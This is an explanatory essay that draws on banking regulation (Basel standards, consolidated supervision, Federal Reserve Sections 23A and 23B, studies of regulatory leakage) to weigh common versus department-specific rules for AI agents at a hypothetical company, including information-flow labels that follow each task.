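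Banks around the world bought securities backed by loans to people with poor credit. When those borrowers began to default, banks in many countries had the same problem at once. Romano points out that banks held more of these securities, on average, than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds, which the Basel rules did not cover, and she takes this as evidence that the rules mattered. She grants that banks might have copied one another anyway, but argues that they learned from the rules which assets to crowd into. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, likewise count the similarity of large banks as a neglected risk to the whole system.

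Calder has five departments. Suppose that any AI rule has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, and that flaws in separately written rules are unrelated.

| | One common rule | Five separate rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one department fails | 10% | 41% |
| Average number of departments that fail | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that all five fail | 10% | 0.001% |

Separate rules make small failures more frequent and company-wide failures very rare. Calder gains from this only if five failures at once do more than five times the harm of one, for example because no department is left to take over urgent work.

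The advantage of different rules shrinks if all five departments use the same AI model, because a fault in the model can make different rules fail at the same time. It also shrinks if work can move between departments, because one flawed rule in a permissive department can then expose the work of all five.

Varied rules also let rule-makers learn. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission lifted a restriction on short selling (selling borrowed shares) for a randomly chosen group of stocks. According to Romano, the harm that company managers had predicted did not appear, and the agency changed the rule. Calder could similarly drop an approval step for half of marketing's teams, chosen at random, and compare the two halves' errors.

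Romano would keep common standards, and she doesn't expect diversity to end crises. Her earlier article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014), proposes letting a country depart from the Basel rules after review by its peers. Regulators would then monitor the departure and withdraw permission if it increased risk to the global system. She also considers some common rules safer than others. A simple leverage ratio, for example, requires the same capital whatever a bank's assets are, so it doesn't steer every bank toward the same investment. By the same reasoning, Calder could safely require every department to keep logs, but it should be wary of exempting one approved model from review, because every department would then rush to use that model.

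Part of her case is weaker inside a company. Basel rules are slow to correct because many countries have to agree, while Calder's chief executive can change a rule in a day.

Letting rules differ also creates ongoing complexity. White (*In Defense of Regulatory Diversity*, 2017) calls US financial regulation "maddeningly complex," with four federal regulators of deposit-taking institutions and at least one more in each state, but wants reformers to weigh the value of diversity against that complexity. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold think different national AI laws can coexist well when compliance is cheap and companies gain little from offering one product everywhere.

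### What a level playing field does to the better regulator

Oates's argument concerns departments with different needs, but departments can also differ in how well they supervise. Morrison and White (2009), in *Level Playing Fields in International Financial Regulation*, model two countries whose bank regulators differ in ability. A level playing field, with the same capital rules in both countries, generally imposes the weaker regulator's standards on the better-regulated country. That country then benefits less from its regulator's skill, and its banking sector shrinks.

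Separate rules have the opposite drawback. In Morrison and White's model, when capital can move, the better banks go to the better-regulated country rather than toward lax rules, and the weaker country is left with a smaller and less efficient banking sector. They call this cherry-picking.

Whether shared or separate rules are better for the two countries together depends on how much their regulators differ in ability. In their 2008 summary of the paper, Morrison and White conclude that regulators of similar ability should share rules, because the stronger one loses little. When abilities are very different, separate rules do less damage. Cherry-picking also matters less if banks can hold licenses in both countries. If the regulators award the licenses well, cherry-picking then affects only local banks that fail to get a second license.

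Calder's lawyers can spot an invented clause in a contract, but its marketing staff usually can't. A common rule that is safe for marketing might ban agents from drafting contracts at all, which would stop legal from using them for work it can supervise well. With separate rules, staff would take their important contracts to legal. Marketing might lose its best projects, but Calder probably wants those contracts to go to legal. If the two departments were about equally good at checking agents' work, a shared rule would do little harm.

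People also use the phrase "level playing field" politically, to oppose stricter rules. Admati and Hellwig (2011) objected to this in *Global "Level-Playing-Field" Arguments are Invalid*, when bankers were lobbying against stronger regulation after the crisis. At Calder, a department head could use the same phrase to stop legal from adopting a stricter rule than other departments have.

### Strict rules and unapproved tools

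Applying one standard to every department removes the differences in strictness between them, but it can give employees a reason to work outside the company's controls. Suppose marketing's controls cost a writer $4 per draft and legal's would cost her $30. She could avoid the controls by pasting the draft into a personal chatbot account, which would take $3 of her time and carry an expected penalty of $6. Under marketing's rule, she would spend $9 to save $4, so she stays with the approved agent. If Calder extends legal's rule to marketing, she would spend $9 to save $30, so she switches to the personal account, and Calder has no log of her work.

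In a parallel case, banks before 2008 packaged loans into securities and sold them, which let them avoid the capital requirements that applied to loans they kept. Romano counts this as one reason these securities grew, but accepts that nobody knows for sure why they arose. They became central to shadow banking, which does the work of banks outside banking regulation. Its liabilities reached about $22 trillion in June 2007, against $14 trillion for traditional banks, though the comparison is rough because the larger number is a gross figure. The Federal Reserve collected little information about the sector.

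Companies facing strict AI laws can comply, evade them or leave the market, as Lancieri and colleagues describe. Meta and Apple, for example, delayed or withheld some AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Marketing writers facing strict AI rules can likewise comply, evade them or write the draft without AI. We would need data on employees' behavior to know how many choose each option.

Supporters of a common standard can fairly answer that any strict rule creates this temptation, including one legal writes for itself. But a lawyer who could lose her license over a leaked file faces a much larger expected penalty than a writer with a trade-fair notice, so she is less likely to switch to a personal account to avoid the same $30 control. Calder could set a lighter rule for everyone and let legal add to it. *Tobin Meets Oates* models public services when people care about equal provision.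 It finds that, for a range of such preferences, a common minimum with local additions is more efficient than the alternatives it analyzes.

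## The case for a common minimum and rules that follow the task

A light minimum that departments can add to gives marketing's writers little reason to abandon the approved agents, but it won't keep payroll queries in finance. Suppose the minimum raises the cost of IT's controls from $6 to $10 per query. Finance's controls still cost $30, and moving a query to IT costs only $5, including the expected penalty, so the queries keep going to IT. The minimum would have to cost $25 on every task, including IT's harmless ones, to keep payroll queries in finance.

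Supporters of a third view therefore want both a common minimum and a rule that a task keeps its obligations when it moves to another department. IT can have light guardrails for its own work, but a payroll query run there still needs finance's approval. Departments can keep different rules, and an agent gains nothing by moving a task to a looser one.

Bank supervisors already work this way in part. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from major economies, sets minimum capital requirements that countries may exceed. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) credits this minimum with preventing "a competitive race to the bottom," though it is assessing the work of a committee it hosts. Countries' rules can still differ above the minimum. To deal with those differences, supervisors oversee whole banking groups, apply the rules of the borrower's country, and limit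 dealings between a bank and its sister companies. Support for this approach in AI is newer and consists of one European law and some experimental software.

### Supervising the whole group

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of wealthy countries, created the Basel Committee in 1974. A year later the committee produced the Concordat, which divided responsibility for overseeing a bank between its home supervisor and the supervisors of the countries where it had offices. The committee's *Consolidated supervision of banks' international activities* (1979) added that supervisors "cannot be fully satisfied about the soundness of individual banks" unless they can examine all of a bank's business worldwide.

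The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), known as the revised Concordat, applies this idea to how home and host supervisors divide their work. The home supervisor has the main responsibility for a foreign branch's solvency, because a branch can't fail separately from its bank. It shares responsibility for a subsidiary's solvency with the host, because a subsidiary's losses could hurt the parent. The home supervisor also adds up the whole group's risks and capital, but the host keeps its own duties. If the host can't do its job, the home supervisor should extend its own supervision or discourage the bank from operating there.

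Capital rules show why the group total matters. According to the Congressional Research Service, US bank holding companies with more than $3 billion in assets must meet capital requirements for the whole group that are at least as strict as those for their banks. Suppose both requirements are 10 percent. If a bank moves a $100 million loan to a sister company that isn't a bank, the bank needs $10 million less capital, but the group needs as much as before. Even under consolidated supervision, however, banking groups have moved some risk to less regulated units.

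The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) became the standard example of a banking group that no supervisor oversaw as a whole. It had a holding company and one bank in Luxembourg, another bank in Grand Cayman, and its working headquarters in London. *The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate report on the affair, explains how each authority could treat BCCI as someone else's responsibility. Luxembourg did not supervise the group because BCCI did no banking business there. The Caymans did not regulate the banks they licensed. The Bank of England considered BCCI foreign. Two audit firms each examined one part of the group.

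GAO's *International Banking* (1994), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how the bank BCCI could move transactions from one subsidiary's accounts to those of units in other countries, where the first subsidiary's supervisors and auditors would not see them. Regulators around the world seized BCCI in July 1991.

The Concordat was already 16 years old, and its 1983 version had warned that a holding company at the head of a group could obstruct supervision. GAO concluded that supervisors had not fully put the committee's principles into practice. BCCI was also an extreme case, because GAO considers fraud on that scale hard to detect under any system. John Heimann, a former head of the US agency that supervises national banks, gave a more ordinary example. He testified that some people who owned both state and national banks had moved assets between them to improve their examination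 results, and that this stopped when the agencies coordinated their examinations. Calder could likewise have one person read finance's and IT's logs for the same week.

After BCCI collapsed, the Basel Committee turned its advice into the *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992). A home supervisor must be able to supervise the whole group, both countries must consent before a bank opens an office abroad, and the home supervisor must be able to collect information from that office. If the host country finds that a bank's home supervisor falls short, it can keep the bank out or restrict the bank's activities. A finance department could similarly refuse to send data to any department whose agents keep logs that finance can't inspect.

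*Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law article, argued that the standards were hard to implement and left gaps that banks could use. GAO also found the standards fairly general and noted that supervisors knew too little about whether their foreign counterparts followed them. The United States went further in a 1991 act, which made approval of a foreign bank's branch depend on comprehensive, consolidated supervision of the bank at home.

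### Applying the borrower's rule

A supervisor who can see a whole group still has to know which country's rule applies to each loan. For the countercyclical capital buffer, an addition to the usual capital requirement, it is the rule of the country where the borrower is. A country turns the buffer on when credit is growing fast enough to threaten the banking system. As the BIS explains, an international bank's buffer is the average of the buffers in the countries where it has lent, weighted by how much it has lent in each.

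Take a bank with $1,000 million in loans, 70 percent of them at home, where the buffer is zero, and 30 percent in a country with a 2 percent buffer. Its own buffer is

0.7 × 0% + 0.3 × 2% = 0.6%,

or $6 million. That is exactly 2 percent of the $300 million it has lent in the stricter country. If it lends another $10 million there, it needs another $200,000 of capital, and so does a local bank that makes the same loan. (The example assumes that all loans are equally risky. The actual weights take risk into account.)

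A foreign branch therefore gets no advantage from its home country's lower buffer. But this form of reciprocity works only if the home supervisor enforces the rate the other country chose. Supervisors also have to know one another's rates, and the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)* page lists the current and announced rates of all its members.

Under reciprocity, the head of IT would enforce finance's approval rule whenever an IT agent touched payroll records. Calder would need a register of every department's controls so that IT's software could look up which ones apply. An approval is also harder to transfer than a percentage, because IT can calculate 2 percent, but its staff may not know whether a payroll query is reasonable. Someone in finance would still have to approve it.

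### Limits on dealings inside a group

US law also restricts what a bank may do with its affiliates, meaning its parent company and most of the other companies the parent controls. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress acted because banks in the 1930s were setting up nonbank companies for business that banks were not allowed to do, then lending to them on favorable terms. Without limits, a bank could end up bearing the risks that the law was meant to keep out of it, with taxpayers backing its deposits.

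The limits are in Sections 23A and 23B of the Federal Reserve Act. The Federal Reserve's *Section 23A. Relations with affiliates* gives the text of the older section. Congress added 23B in 1987, according to *Related Organizations* (2025), a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation manual for bank examiners.

| What the law restricts | Limit |
|---|---|
| Loans to, purchases from and similar dealings with one affiliate | 10% of the bank's capital stock and surplus |
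| The same dealings with all affiliates together | 20% of the bank's capital stock and surplus |
| Collateral for a loan to an affiliate | 100% of the loan if the collateral is US government debt, 110% for state or local debt, 120% for other debt, 130% for stock, leases or property |
| Buying low-quality assets, such as loans more than 30 days overdue, from an affiliate | Prohibited, unless the bank assessed the credit independently and committed to buy before the affiliate did |
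| Terms of the deal (23B) | At least as favorable to the bank as in comparable deals with outsiders |

A bank with $500 million in capital stock and surplus can therefore have up to $50 million in such dealings with one affiliate and up to $100 million with all of them. If it lends an affiliate $10 million against shares, the shares must be worth at least $13 million and can't be shares in that affiliate or any other.

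Section 23A also treats a bank's deal with a third party as a deal with an affiliate, to the extent that the affiliate receives or benefits from the proceeds. If a bank lends a customer $10 million and $6 million of it goes to the bank's affiliate, that $6 million counts toward the limits. Similarly, under the task rule, a payroll query stays subject to finance's controls no matter how many agents pass it on.

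Section 23B, titled *Restrictions on transactions with affiliates* in the U.S. Code, offers a possible model for testing hand-offs. It requires a bank to deal with its affiliates on market terms, for services as well as loans. Where no comparable deal exists, the bank must use the terms it would in good faith offer an outsider. Finance could similarly ask whether it would let an outside contractor's agent search the payroll database under the same conditions. If it wouldn't, the fact that Finance and IT belong to the same organization is a weak reason to let IT's agent do so.

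Sections 23A and 23B restrict dealings inside a group but do not ban them. Two US banks that are each at least 80 percent owned by the same holding company can deal with each other almost freely. They are exempt from the percentage limits, though they still can't sell each other low-quality assets. The exemption doesn't extend to the group's foreign banks. Calder could similarly let agents pass work freely between departments with the same controls. It could cap how many payroll records any other department's agents may receive in a day, to limit the damage if the other controls fail.

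### A law that follows the output

The European Union's AI Act applies the same principle to the output of AI systems. Article 2 covers providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their work, even if they are outside the EU, "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union." An explanatory recital gives the example of a European company that contracts work to a foreign company, which uses a high-risk AI system to do it. The recital refers to output *intended* for use in the Union, so it is less clear whether the Act covers output that ends up there unexpectedly.

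Article 2 has applied since February 2025, but the duties that depend on it take effect in stages. The rules for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants, were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. A foreign company therefore has to check both whether the Act covers its system and whether the relevant duty has taken effect.

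If the law on ranking job applicants in Calder's home country worked like the AI Act, the overseas office would need the written assessment to rank applicants for a job at head office, but not for a job in its own building. Where the agent ran would make no difference. European regulators may struggle to enforce such a rule against a foreign company with no office in Europe. Calder could enforce it more easily because it employs the people in both offices, and it could adopt the rule as company policy even if the law did not require it.

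### A label for every task

Under the third view, an organization would label each task with the data it uses, who requested it, the tools it needs and where its result takes effect. It would then require the task to meet the controls of every policy domain it touches.

The logic comes from computer security. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Dorothy Denning assigned every piece of information to a class and specified which classes it could flow into. When a program combines two pieces, the result belongs to the lowest class at least as high as both. A lattice is an ordering in which such a class always exists, even when neither of the two is higher than the other.

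That suits Calder, whose domains can't be ranked from strictest to loosest. Let each label be a set of domains. A payroll record has the label {finance} and a personnel file has {HR}, and neither set contains the other. A document that draws on both gets

{finance} ∪ {HR} = {finance, HR},

which is higher than either. An agent may receive the document only if it meets the controls of both departments.

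Denning's classes control where information may go, while Calder's labels must also trigger actions, such as an approval. Some of these actions conflict. If one department requires agents to delete their working files after 30 days and another requires them to keep the files for a year, no agent can follow both rules. The software should then stop the task and ask a person.

Ordinary software outside the AI model should attach the label and check it at every hand-off. Reid and colleagues list lost and misread information among the ways communication between agents fails, so a label carried only in the agents' messages to each other could be lost or misread too.

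Researchers have built agents that work roughly like this. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., 2025) presents Fides, which labels data by how confidential and trustworthy it is and enforces the resulting rules with conventional code. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, which attaches permissions to data and checks them whenever the agent uses a tool. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent.

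Both systems are meant to stop attackers from hijacking an agent with hidden instructions. Their tests suggest that labels can follow data through an agent's work with a modest loss of usefulness. The tests did not cover departments with different rules, which would also have to agree on what the labels mean.

That agreement belongs in the common minimum. Every department would have to read and respect the others' labels, keep logs the others can check, and name someone who answers for its controls. These duties add little work to a harmless task. A trade-fair notice with no sensitive data, for example, needs no extra approval. But if one department ignored the labels, work could again pass through it under looser controls, so the minimum has to be the same everywhere even though the controls above it differ.

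### One payroll query under the rule

Suppose the finance analyst again wants a list of overtime claims that don't match payroll records, and the claims are in HR's personnel files. The finance agent proposes handing the query to an IT agent.

| Part of the label | In this query | Controls that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Payroll records and personnel files | Finance: a person approves the request, and staff read the logs weekly. HR: agents send nothing outside the company. |
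| Requester | An analyst in finance | Finance's controls, which already apply |
| Tools | IT's database agent | IT: the software keeps a log. |
| Place of effect | Head office | No additional control for this kind of task |

1. The software attaches the label when the analyst makes the request. It lists finance and HR.
2. When the finance agent proposes the hand-off, the software adds IT and looks up all three departments' controls.
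3. Nobody has approved the request yet, so the software holds it and notifies an approver in finance, who can see what data the query needs and that an IT agent would run it.
4. After the approval, the IT agent runs the query. The log goes to the staff in finance who read payroll logs each week, as well as to IT.
5. The IT agent returns the list, which keeps the finance and HR labels. If a marketing agent later receives the list and tries to email it to a supplier, HR's rule blocks the message, although the marketing agent never opened a personnel file.

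The analyst can still use IT's better tools, but no longer saves money by avoiding finance's approval. Sending the query through IT used to cost $11, including the expected penalty. It now costs $37: $30 for finance's approval, $6 for IT's log and $1 for the hand-off. The expected penalty is gone because the hand-off is allowed. HR's automatic block costs almost nothing on either route. Keeping the query in finance costs $30, so sending it to IT makes sense only if IT's tools save more than $7, for instance by making fewer errors.

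The rule also helps Calder tell specialization from arbitrage, because queries that still go to IT probably go there for its tools.

### When everything gets the strictest treatment

The main cost of labels is that they accumulate. Combining two documents can add domains to a label but never remove any. Suppose 5 percent of Calder's documents carry finance's label, and an agent reads 20 documents at random to write a summary. The chance that at least one of them has the label is

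1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

With 50 documents, it is 92 percent. Other agents then read the summaries, so the share of labeled documents keeps growing.

If agents write 1,000 such summaries a month, about 640 need a $30 approval. If only 50 of those 640 reveal anything about payroll, Calder spends $17,700 a month on unnecessary approvals for the other 590. The approvers may also stop reading carefully, since nearly every request is harmless. The company would then be close to having a single strict standard for everyone, which would tempt employees to use personal chatbot accounts.

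AI models make the problem worse. Engineers can often trace which inputs affected a conventional program's output, but a language model's answer may depend on anything it has read. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024), Siddiqui and colleagues consider it too conservative to give the output the strictest label of any input. They propose keeping only the labels of inputs that influenced the answer. In their tests with an agent, this improved on the simpler method of having the model predict the right label in more than 85 percent of cases. But estimates of influence can be wrong, and a mistake could release information the label was supposed to protect.

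Calder can also slow the accumulation by having agents read less. Fides can pass data from one tool to another without showing it to the model that plans the work, so the data's label doesn't spread to everything the model does next. Calder's summary agent could likewise search for the three documents it needs instead of reading all 20.

### Who may remove a label

Some results no longer contain the information the label protects. If an agent turns the overtime list into a count of mismatched claims per month, without names or amounts, the count probably doesn't need finance's approval every time someone opens it. Supporters of labels therefore allow relabeling if someone reviews it.

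The choice of reviewer matters because, if any department could remove any label, agents would send work to whichever one removed labels most readily, and the strictness gap would reappear there. Myers and Liskov's *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (1997) describes a system in which each owner of data can relax only its own restrictions. At Calder, finance could remove its own label from the count but not HR's, and IT could remove neither.

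Even an owner can be too lenient, particularly if someone else would suffer the harm. Section 23A addresses this by letting a second agency object. The Federal Reserve can exempt a type of transaction by regulation if it finds that the exemption serves the public interest and the law's purposes. It must then notify the FDIC, which has 60 days to object that the exemption poses an unacceptable risk to the deposit insurance fund. A leak of payroll data would hurt employees more than it would hurt finance, so Calder could give HR the same right to object when finance wants to drop a label.

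Calder could review a type of result once, such as the monthly count, because reviewing every document would be as slow as approving every task. If that review costs $300 and each avoided approval saves $30, it pays for itself after ten uses. The reviewer would have to set conditions, because a count for a team of one reveals that person's claims. Calder would also have to repeat the review whenever the data or the agent changed.

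## Whether banking groups move business to their less regulated units

Banking groups move business to their less regulated units when the rules for their banks tighten. In the UK, and in a sample of 27 countries, lending under looser rules replaced a third or more of what regulated banks cut. In the United States after 2015, banking groups moved capital into their strictly regulated banks, and the units that supplied it became riskier.

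### UK lending that moved to foreign branches

From 1998 to 2007, the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) set a separate capital requirement for each bank and changed it over time. The requirements ranged from 8 to 23 percent. The UK subsidiaries of foreign banks had to meet these requirements, but their UK branches were supervised by their home regulators, who typically required 8 percent.

Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used this arrangement to measure leakage with data on 277 banks, 173 of them foreign branches. The FSA based its decisions about requirements mostly on how a bank organized itself and reported its business, so the economists could treat changes in requirements as unrelated to the bank's lending plans. If the FSA had instead raised requirements for banks whose loans were going bad, a simple before-and-after comparison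 would have been misleading, because those banks might have lent less anyway. The economists also adjusted for loan demand, using employment growth in the industries each bank lent to.

Regulated banks cut their lending by about 7 percent for each percentage point added to their requirement. Foreign branches lent enough extra to replace about one third of the cut, so the higher requirement still reduced lending overall.

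### Transfers inside a group and competition between groups

A foreign branch might lend more because its parent shifts loans to it from a UK subsidiary, or because it wins customers from an unrelated bank. Only the first, a shift within one group, resembles Calder's finance department sending a query to IT.

In a companion study, *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied*, Aiyar, Calomiris and colleagues (2014) separated the two by matching branches to their parent companies by hand. They found 21 branches whose parent also owned a UK subsidiary and 96 whose parent did not. They then estimated separately how a branch's lending to businesses responded to a new requirement for its sister subsidiary and to new requirements for other banks. If branches only competed for customers, a new requirement for the sister subsidiary would affect a branch's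 lending no more than one for any other bank.

Branches responded roughly twice as strongly to a higher requirement at a sister subsidiary as to a comparable rise at other banks. When a subsidiary's requirement rose by one percentage point, a sister branch that was small relative to the subsidiary lent 40 to 46 percent more over four quarters. A comparable rise at other banks increased a branch's lending by 19 to 24 percent. These estimates account for the relative sizes of the branch and the subsidiary. Without that adjustment, the response to a sister subsidiary was only 22 to 60 percent stronger than the response to other banks.

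Aiyar and colleagues had expected a stronger response inside groups for three reasons. The branch can keep a customer the group already knows, and the group can often move an existing loan onto the branch's balance sheet. The branch may also have learned of the new requirement weeks or months early, because the FSA did not publish these changes.

The percentages are large partly because the branches were small. The average sister branch had £1.2 billion in business loans, while the average subsidiary in such a pair had £8.8 billion. Judging by the study's averages, the 96 unrelated branches together lent about £56 billion and the 21 sister branches about £24 billion, so most of the leakage did not necessarily happen inside groups, even though each sister branch responded strongly. If the UK had made every foreign bank choose between a branch and a subsidiary, unrelated branches would still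 have taken some of the business.

Branches lent more when a sister subsidiary's requirement rose, but they did not lend significantly less when it fell. A temporary increase could therefore move business permanently. This result is less certain than the others because it is based on 21 branches and did not hold up when the economists divided the data further.

### Lending through a group's nonbank units

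A banking group can also lend through a nonbank, a financial company that does not take deposits, such as a securities broker, an insurer or a consumer lender. In *Banking on Nonbanks*, Albuquerque, Cerutti and colleagues (2026) studied syndicated loans, which several lenders make jointly to one company, by 963 banking groups in 27 countries from 2005 to 2023. They compared bank and nonbank units of the same group that lent to the same company in the same quarter, so changes in that company's demand for loans could not explain differences between the units' lending.

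The rules in question included limits on credit growth and restrictions on certain loans. After a tightening of typical size (one standard deviation), bank units lent 1 percent less and nonbank units lent 1 percent more. Nonbank units made 28.4 percent of the loans. In a group that lends $1,000 million, the bank units therefore cut $7.16 million and the nonbank units add $2.84 million:

leakage = 2.84 ÷ 7.16 = 40%.

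Albuquerque and colleagues report that groups offset more than half of the contraction. As a share of what the bank units actually cut, the leakage is two fifths, not far from the UK figure. Their number is higher because they compare the group's total fall, 0.43 percent, with a hypothetical fall of 1 percent across the whole group, which assumes that the nonbank units would otherwise have cut their lending too.

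Common ownership seems to have mattered. Nonbanks outside banking groups lent less, relative to banks, after the rules tightened. Groups with little capital also shifted more lending to their nonbank units than better-capitalized groups did, as expected if they wanted to avoid the cost of the rules. The results come mainly from US groups and, to a lesser extent, euro area groups. UK groups showed no significant shift.

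The shift in lending did not clearly add risk. Nonbank units generally lent more to some kinds of risky borrowers, but the additional loans did not go disproportionately to those borrowers.

Capital rules had the opposite effect. When authorities raised capital requirements, nonbank units lent 1.4 percent less relative to the group's bank units. Albuquerque and colleagues attribute this to group-wide capital requirements, under which moving a loan to another unit does not reduce the capital the group must hold. Supporters of consolidated supervision would hope for this result. However, a group can also respond to a capital rule by moving capital rather than loans.

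### US groups moved capital into their banks

In January 2015, new minimum capital ratios took effect for US banks under Basel III, the international agreement that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Banks calculate these ratios by dividing their capital by their risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans more heavily than safe ones. Common equity, the strictest category of capital, consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained profits.

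| Minimum capital | Before 2015 | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common equity | None | 4.5% | 7.0% |
| Tier 1 (common equity and similar capital) | 4.0% | 6.0% | 8.5% |
| Total capital | 8.0% | 8.0% | 10.5% |

Each bank in a group had to meet these minimums individually. The group's nonbank units did not, although their assets counted toward the requirements for the whole group. *Regulatory Arbitrage Within the Firm* (Cetorelli and Kundu, 2026) examines how groups responded to this difference. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York published the paper in one of its series in May 2026, with a notice that the findings are preliminary.

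For example, a hypothetical group owns a bank with $1,000 million in risk-weighted assets and $60 million in common equity, and a securities broker with $100 million in assets and $69 million in equity. The bank needs another $10 million in common equity to meet the 7 percent requirement. The group could sell new shares to outside investors, but that is expensive. Instead, the broker pays its parent a $10 million dividend, and the parent uses the money to buy new shares in the bank, which then meets the requirement. The broker's equity falls from 69 percent of its assets to 66 percent, and the two companies' combined equity is still $129 million.

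Nonbank units are a convenient source because they hold so much equity. The median nonbank's equity is 69 percent of its assets, compared with about 10 percent for a bank, according to *Capitalizing on Nonbanks* (2026), the first of three posts on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog in which Cetorelli and Kundu summarize their work. The median nonbank has less than 2.5 percent of its group's assets but almost 16 percent of the group's equity.

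Banking groups' own filings show that they moved equity from their nonbanks to their banks after 2015, according to Liberty Street Economics' *How Basel III Changes Where Capital Sits* (2026). Parents invested more equity in their banks and less in their nonbanks, by nearly equal amounts. Nonbanks paid their parents much larger dividends, while dividends from banks hardly changed. Banks also kept more of their profits. Groups whose nonbanks had more equity to spare moved more of it, and complex groups sold fewer new shares to outside investors than before.

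### How a 1980s law helps identify the cause

Basel III applied to every US banking group at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Comparing groups that own many nonbanks with groups that own few could mislead, because their managers may handle capital differently for unrelated reasons.

Cetorelli and Kundu therefore used an instrument, a variable that affects how many nonbanks a group owns but should have no other connection with its response to Basel III. They chose the year in which a group's home state opened its banking market to banks from other states. States did this at different times, mostly because of local politics, until a federal law opened the whole country in 1994. A group whose state opened in 1984 had ten years before the federal law to expand and add new kinds of business, while a group whose state opened in 1991 had three. Groups that had more time still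 own more nonbanks today.

After 2015, a group's banks had 0.74 percentage points more excess capital for each additional year. Excess capital is the capital a bank holds above its minimum requirements, as a share of risk-weighted assets. Early and late states typically differ by seven years, which corresponds to about 5 percentage points. The groups as a whole showed no significant change in excess capital, total assets or lending.

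In their summary, Cetorelli and Kundu report a difference of 5 to 8 percentage points between these banks and similar stand-alone banks. Simple averages give a somewhat smaller difference. The banks' excess capital rose from 13.9 to 17.7 percent in groups with nonbanks and fell from 9.1 to 8.7 percent in groups without them, so the gap grew by 4.2 points. By 2020 the gap was 8 to 10 points, but nearly 5 points of it predated Basel III.

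Cetorelli and Kundu checked whether chance could explain the result by shuffling the deregulation years among the groups 1,000 times. No shuffle produced an effect as large as the real one. Other explanations remain possible. For example, groups from states that deregulated early were also larger, and although the estimates adjust for size, early deregulation might have shaped these groups in ways nobody measured. The recorded flows of dividends and investments make Cetorelli and Kundu's explanation more convincing than the instrument alone would.

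### Safer banks and weaker nonbanks

The banks became safer. They wrote off fewer loans, put more of their money into securities and cash, and did not take greater risks to make up for the cost of the additional capital.

The nonbanks that supplied capital to their groups' more regulated banks became weaker. They withdrew from trading, advice and venture capital, which require a lot of equity, and made more consumer loans. The share of their borrowers at least 90 days behind on payments rose by 2.7 percentage points for each additional year since deregulation. Lending by the groups' banks stayed roughly flat, while new lending and risk grew in the less regulated nonbanks.

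The direction of these effects on nonbanks is more reliable than their size. A nonbank's chance of losing money in a given period rose by 15.2 percentage points for each additional year. Over the same seven years used for the banks' result, that would be a rise of 106 points, but a probability can't rise by more than 100. The estimate can describe small differences between groups but not the full difference between early and late states.

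The riskier lending doesn't necessarily contradict Albuquerque and colleagues, who found no shift toward riskier borrowers. They studied loans to companies, whereas the US nonbanks expanded consumer lending and reduced commercial lending. That may also be why the study found that nonbank units lend relatively less after capital rules tighten.

For the US groups as a whole, profits rose and write-offs fell, so the weaker nonbanks are a danger mainly if their losses could reach the banks.

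### What happens if the nonbanks lose money

A nonbank's losses can reach a bank in the same group because the parent often rescues its nonbanks, even when it has no legal duty to. The parent then has less spare capital to support the bank. In the financial crisis, Citigroup took back about $49 billion in assets from investment vehicles it had kept off its balance sheet.

Cetorelli and Kundu estimated the possible cost with a stress test, a calculation of what a group would need after a given loss. They assumed that every nonbank loses a share of its assets and that the parent then restores its equity to 40 percent of assets:

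capital needed = 40% of assets − (equity − loss).

If the result is negative, the parent pays nothing. A nonbank with $100 million in assets and $30 million in equity that loses $5 million would need $15 million.

| Loss on nonbank assets | Share of spare capital the average group needs | Share needed by a group at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 89% |
| 5% | 18% | 99% |
| 15% | 24% | 129% |

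About 4 percent of groups would use up all their spare capital with a 5 percent loss, rising to about 6 percent of groups with a 15 percent loss.

Most of the cost comes from reaching the 40 percent target rather than from covering losses. The nonbank in the example would need $10 million even if it lost nothing, because it starts below the target. That is why the average group needs nearly as much after a 1 percent loss as after a 5 percent loss. A parent might well settle for less than 40 percent, which is about four times the typical ratio at a bank. But the test uses balance sheets from early 2013, before the nonbanks gave up capital, so it may understate what they would need now.

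Cetorelli and Kundu then compared the cost of these rescues with what the banks had gained. Their July 2026 estimates, published in *Nonbank Subsidiaries and the Hidden Fragility of Internal Capital Markets Reallocation* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), differ considerably from their May estimates.

| Share of the bank's capital gain lost to rescues | Typical group | Most exposed groups |
|---|---|---|
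| May paper | 8% | 71% |
| July post, if the parent covers part of the need | About 20% | More than 70% |
| July post, if the parent covers all of it | Just under 40% | More than 100% |

In both versions, the typical group keeps most of the gain. The most exposed groups still improve slightly in the May paper, but in the July post they end up worse off than before if they fully rescue their nonbanks. Nobody has estimated how much of the need parents would cover, so the evidence supports a warning about some groups but not the conclusion that Basel III made US banking groups less safe.

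### Why group supervision did not prevent it

The Federal Reserve supervised these groups on a consolidated basis throughout and could see the filings that Cetorelli and Kundu later used, but the transfers broke no rule. The bank met its requirement, the group's total capital stayed the same, and the nonbank had no minimum of its own to breach. SUERF's *Banking on Nonbanks*, a policy brief on the 27-country study, also notes that US capital and liquidity rules apply mainly to the holding company and the bank, which leaves groups room to adjust internally.

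Sections 23A and 23B, which limit a bank's dealings with its affiliates, did not stop the transfers either. The money went to the parent as a dividend, and the parent then invested it in the bank. The two sections mostly do not restrict either step.

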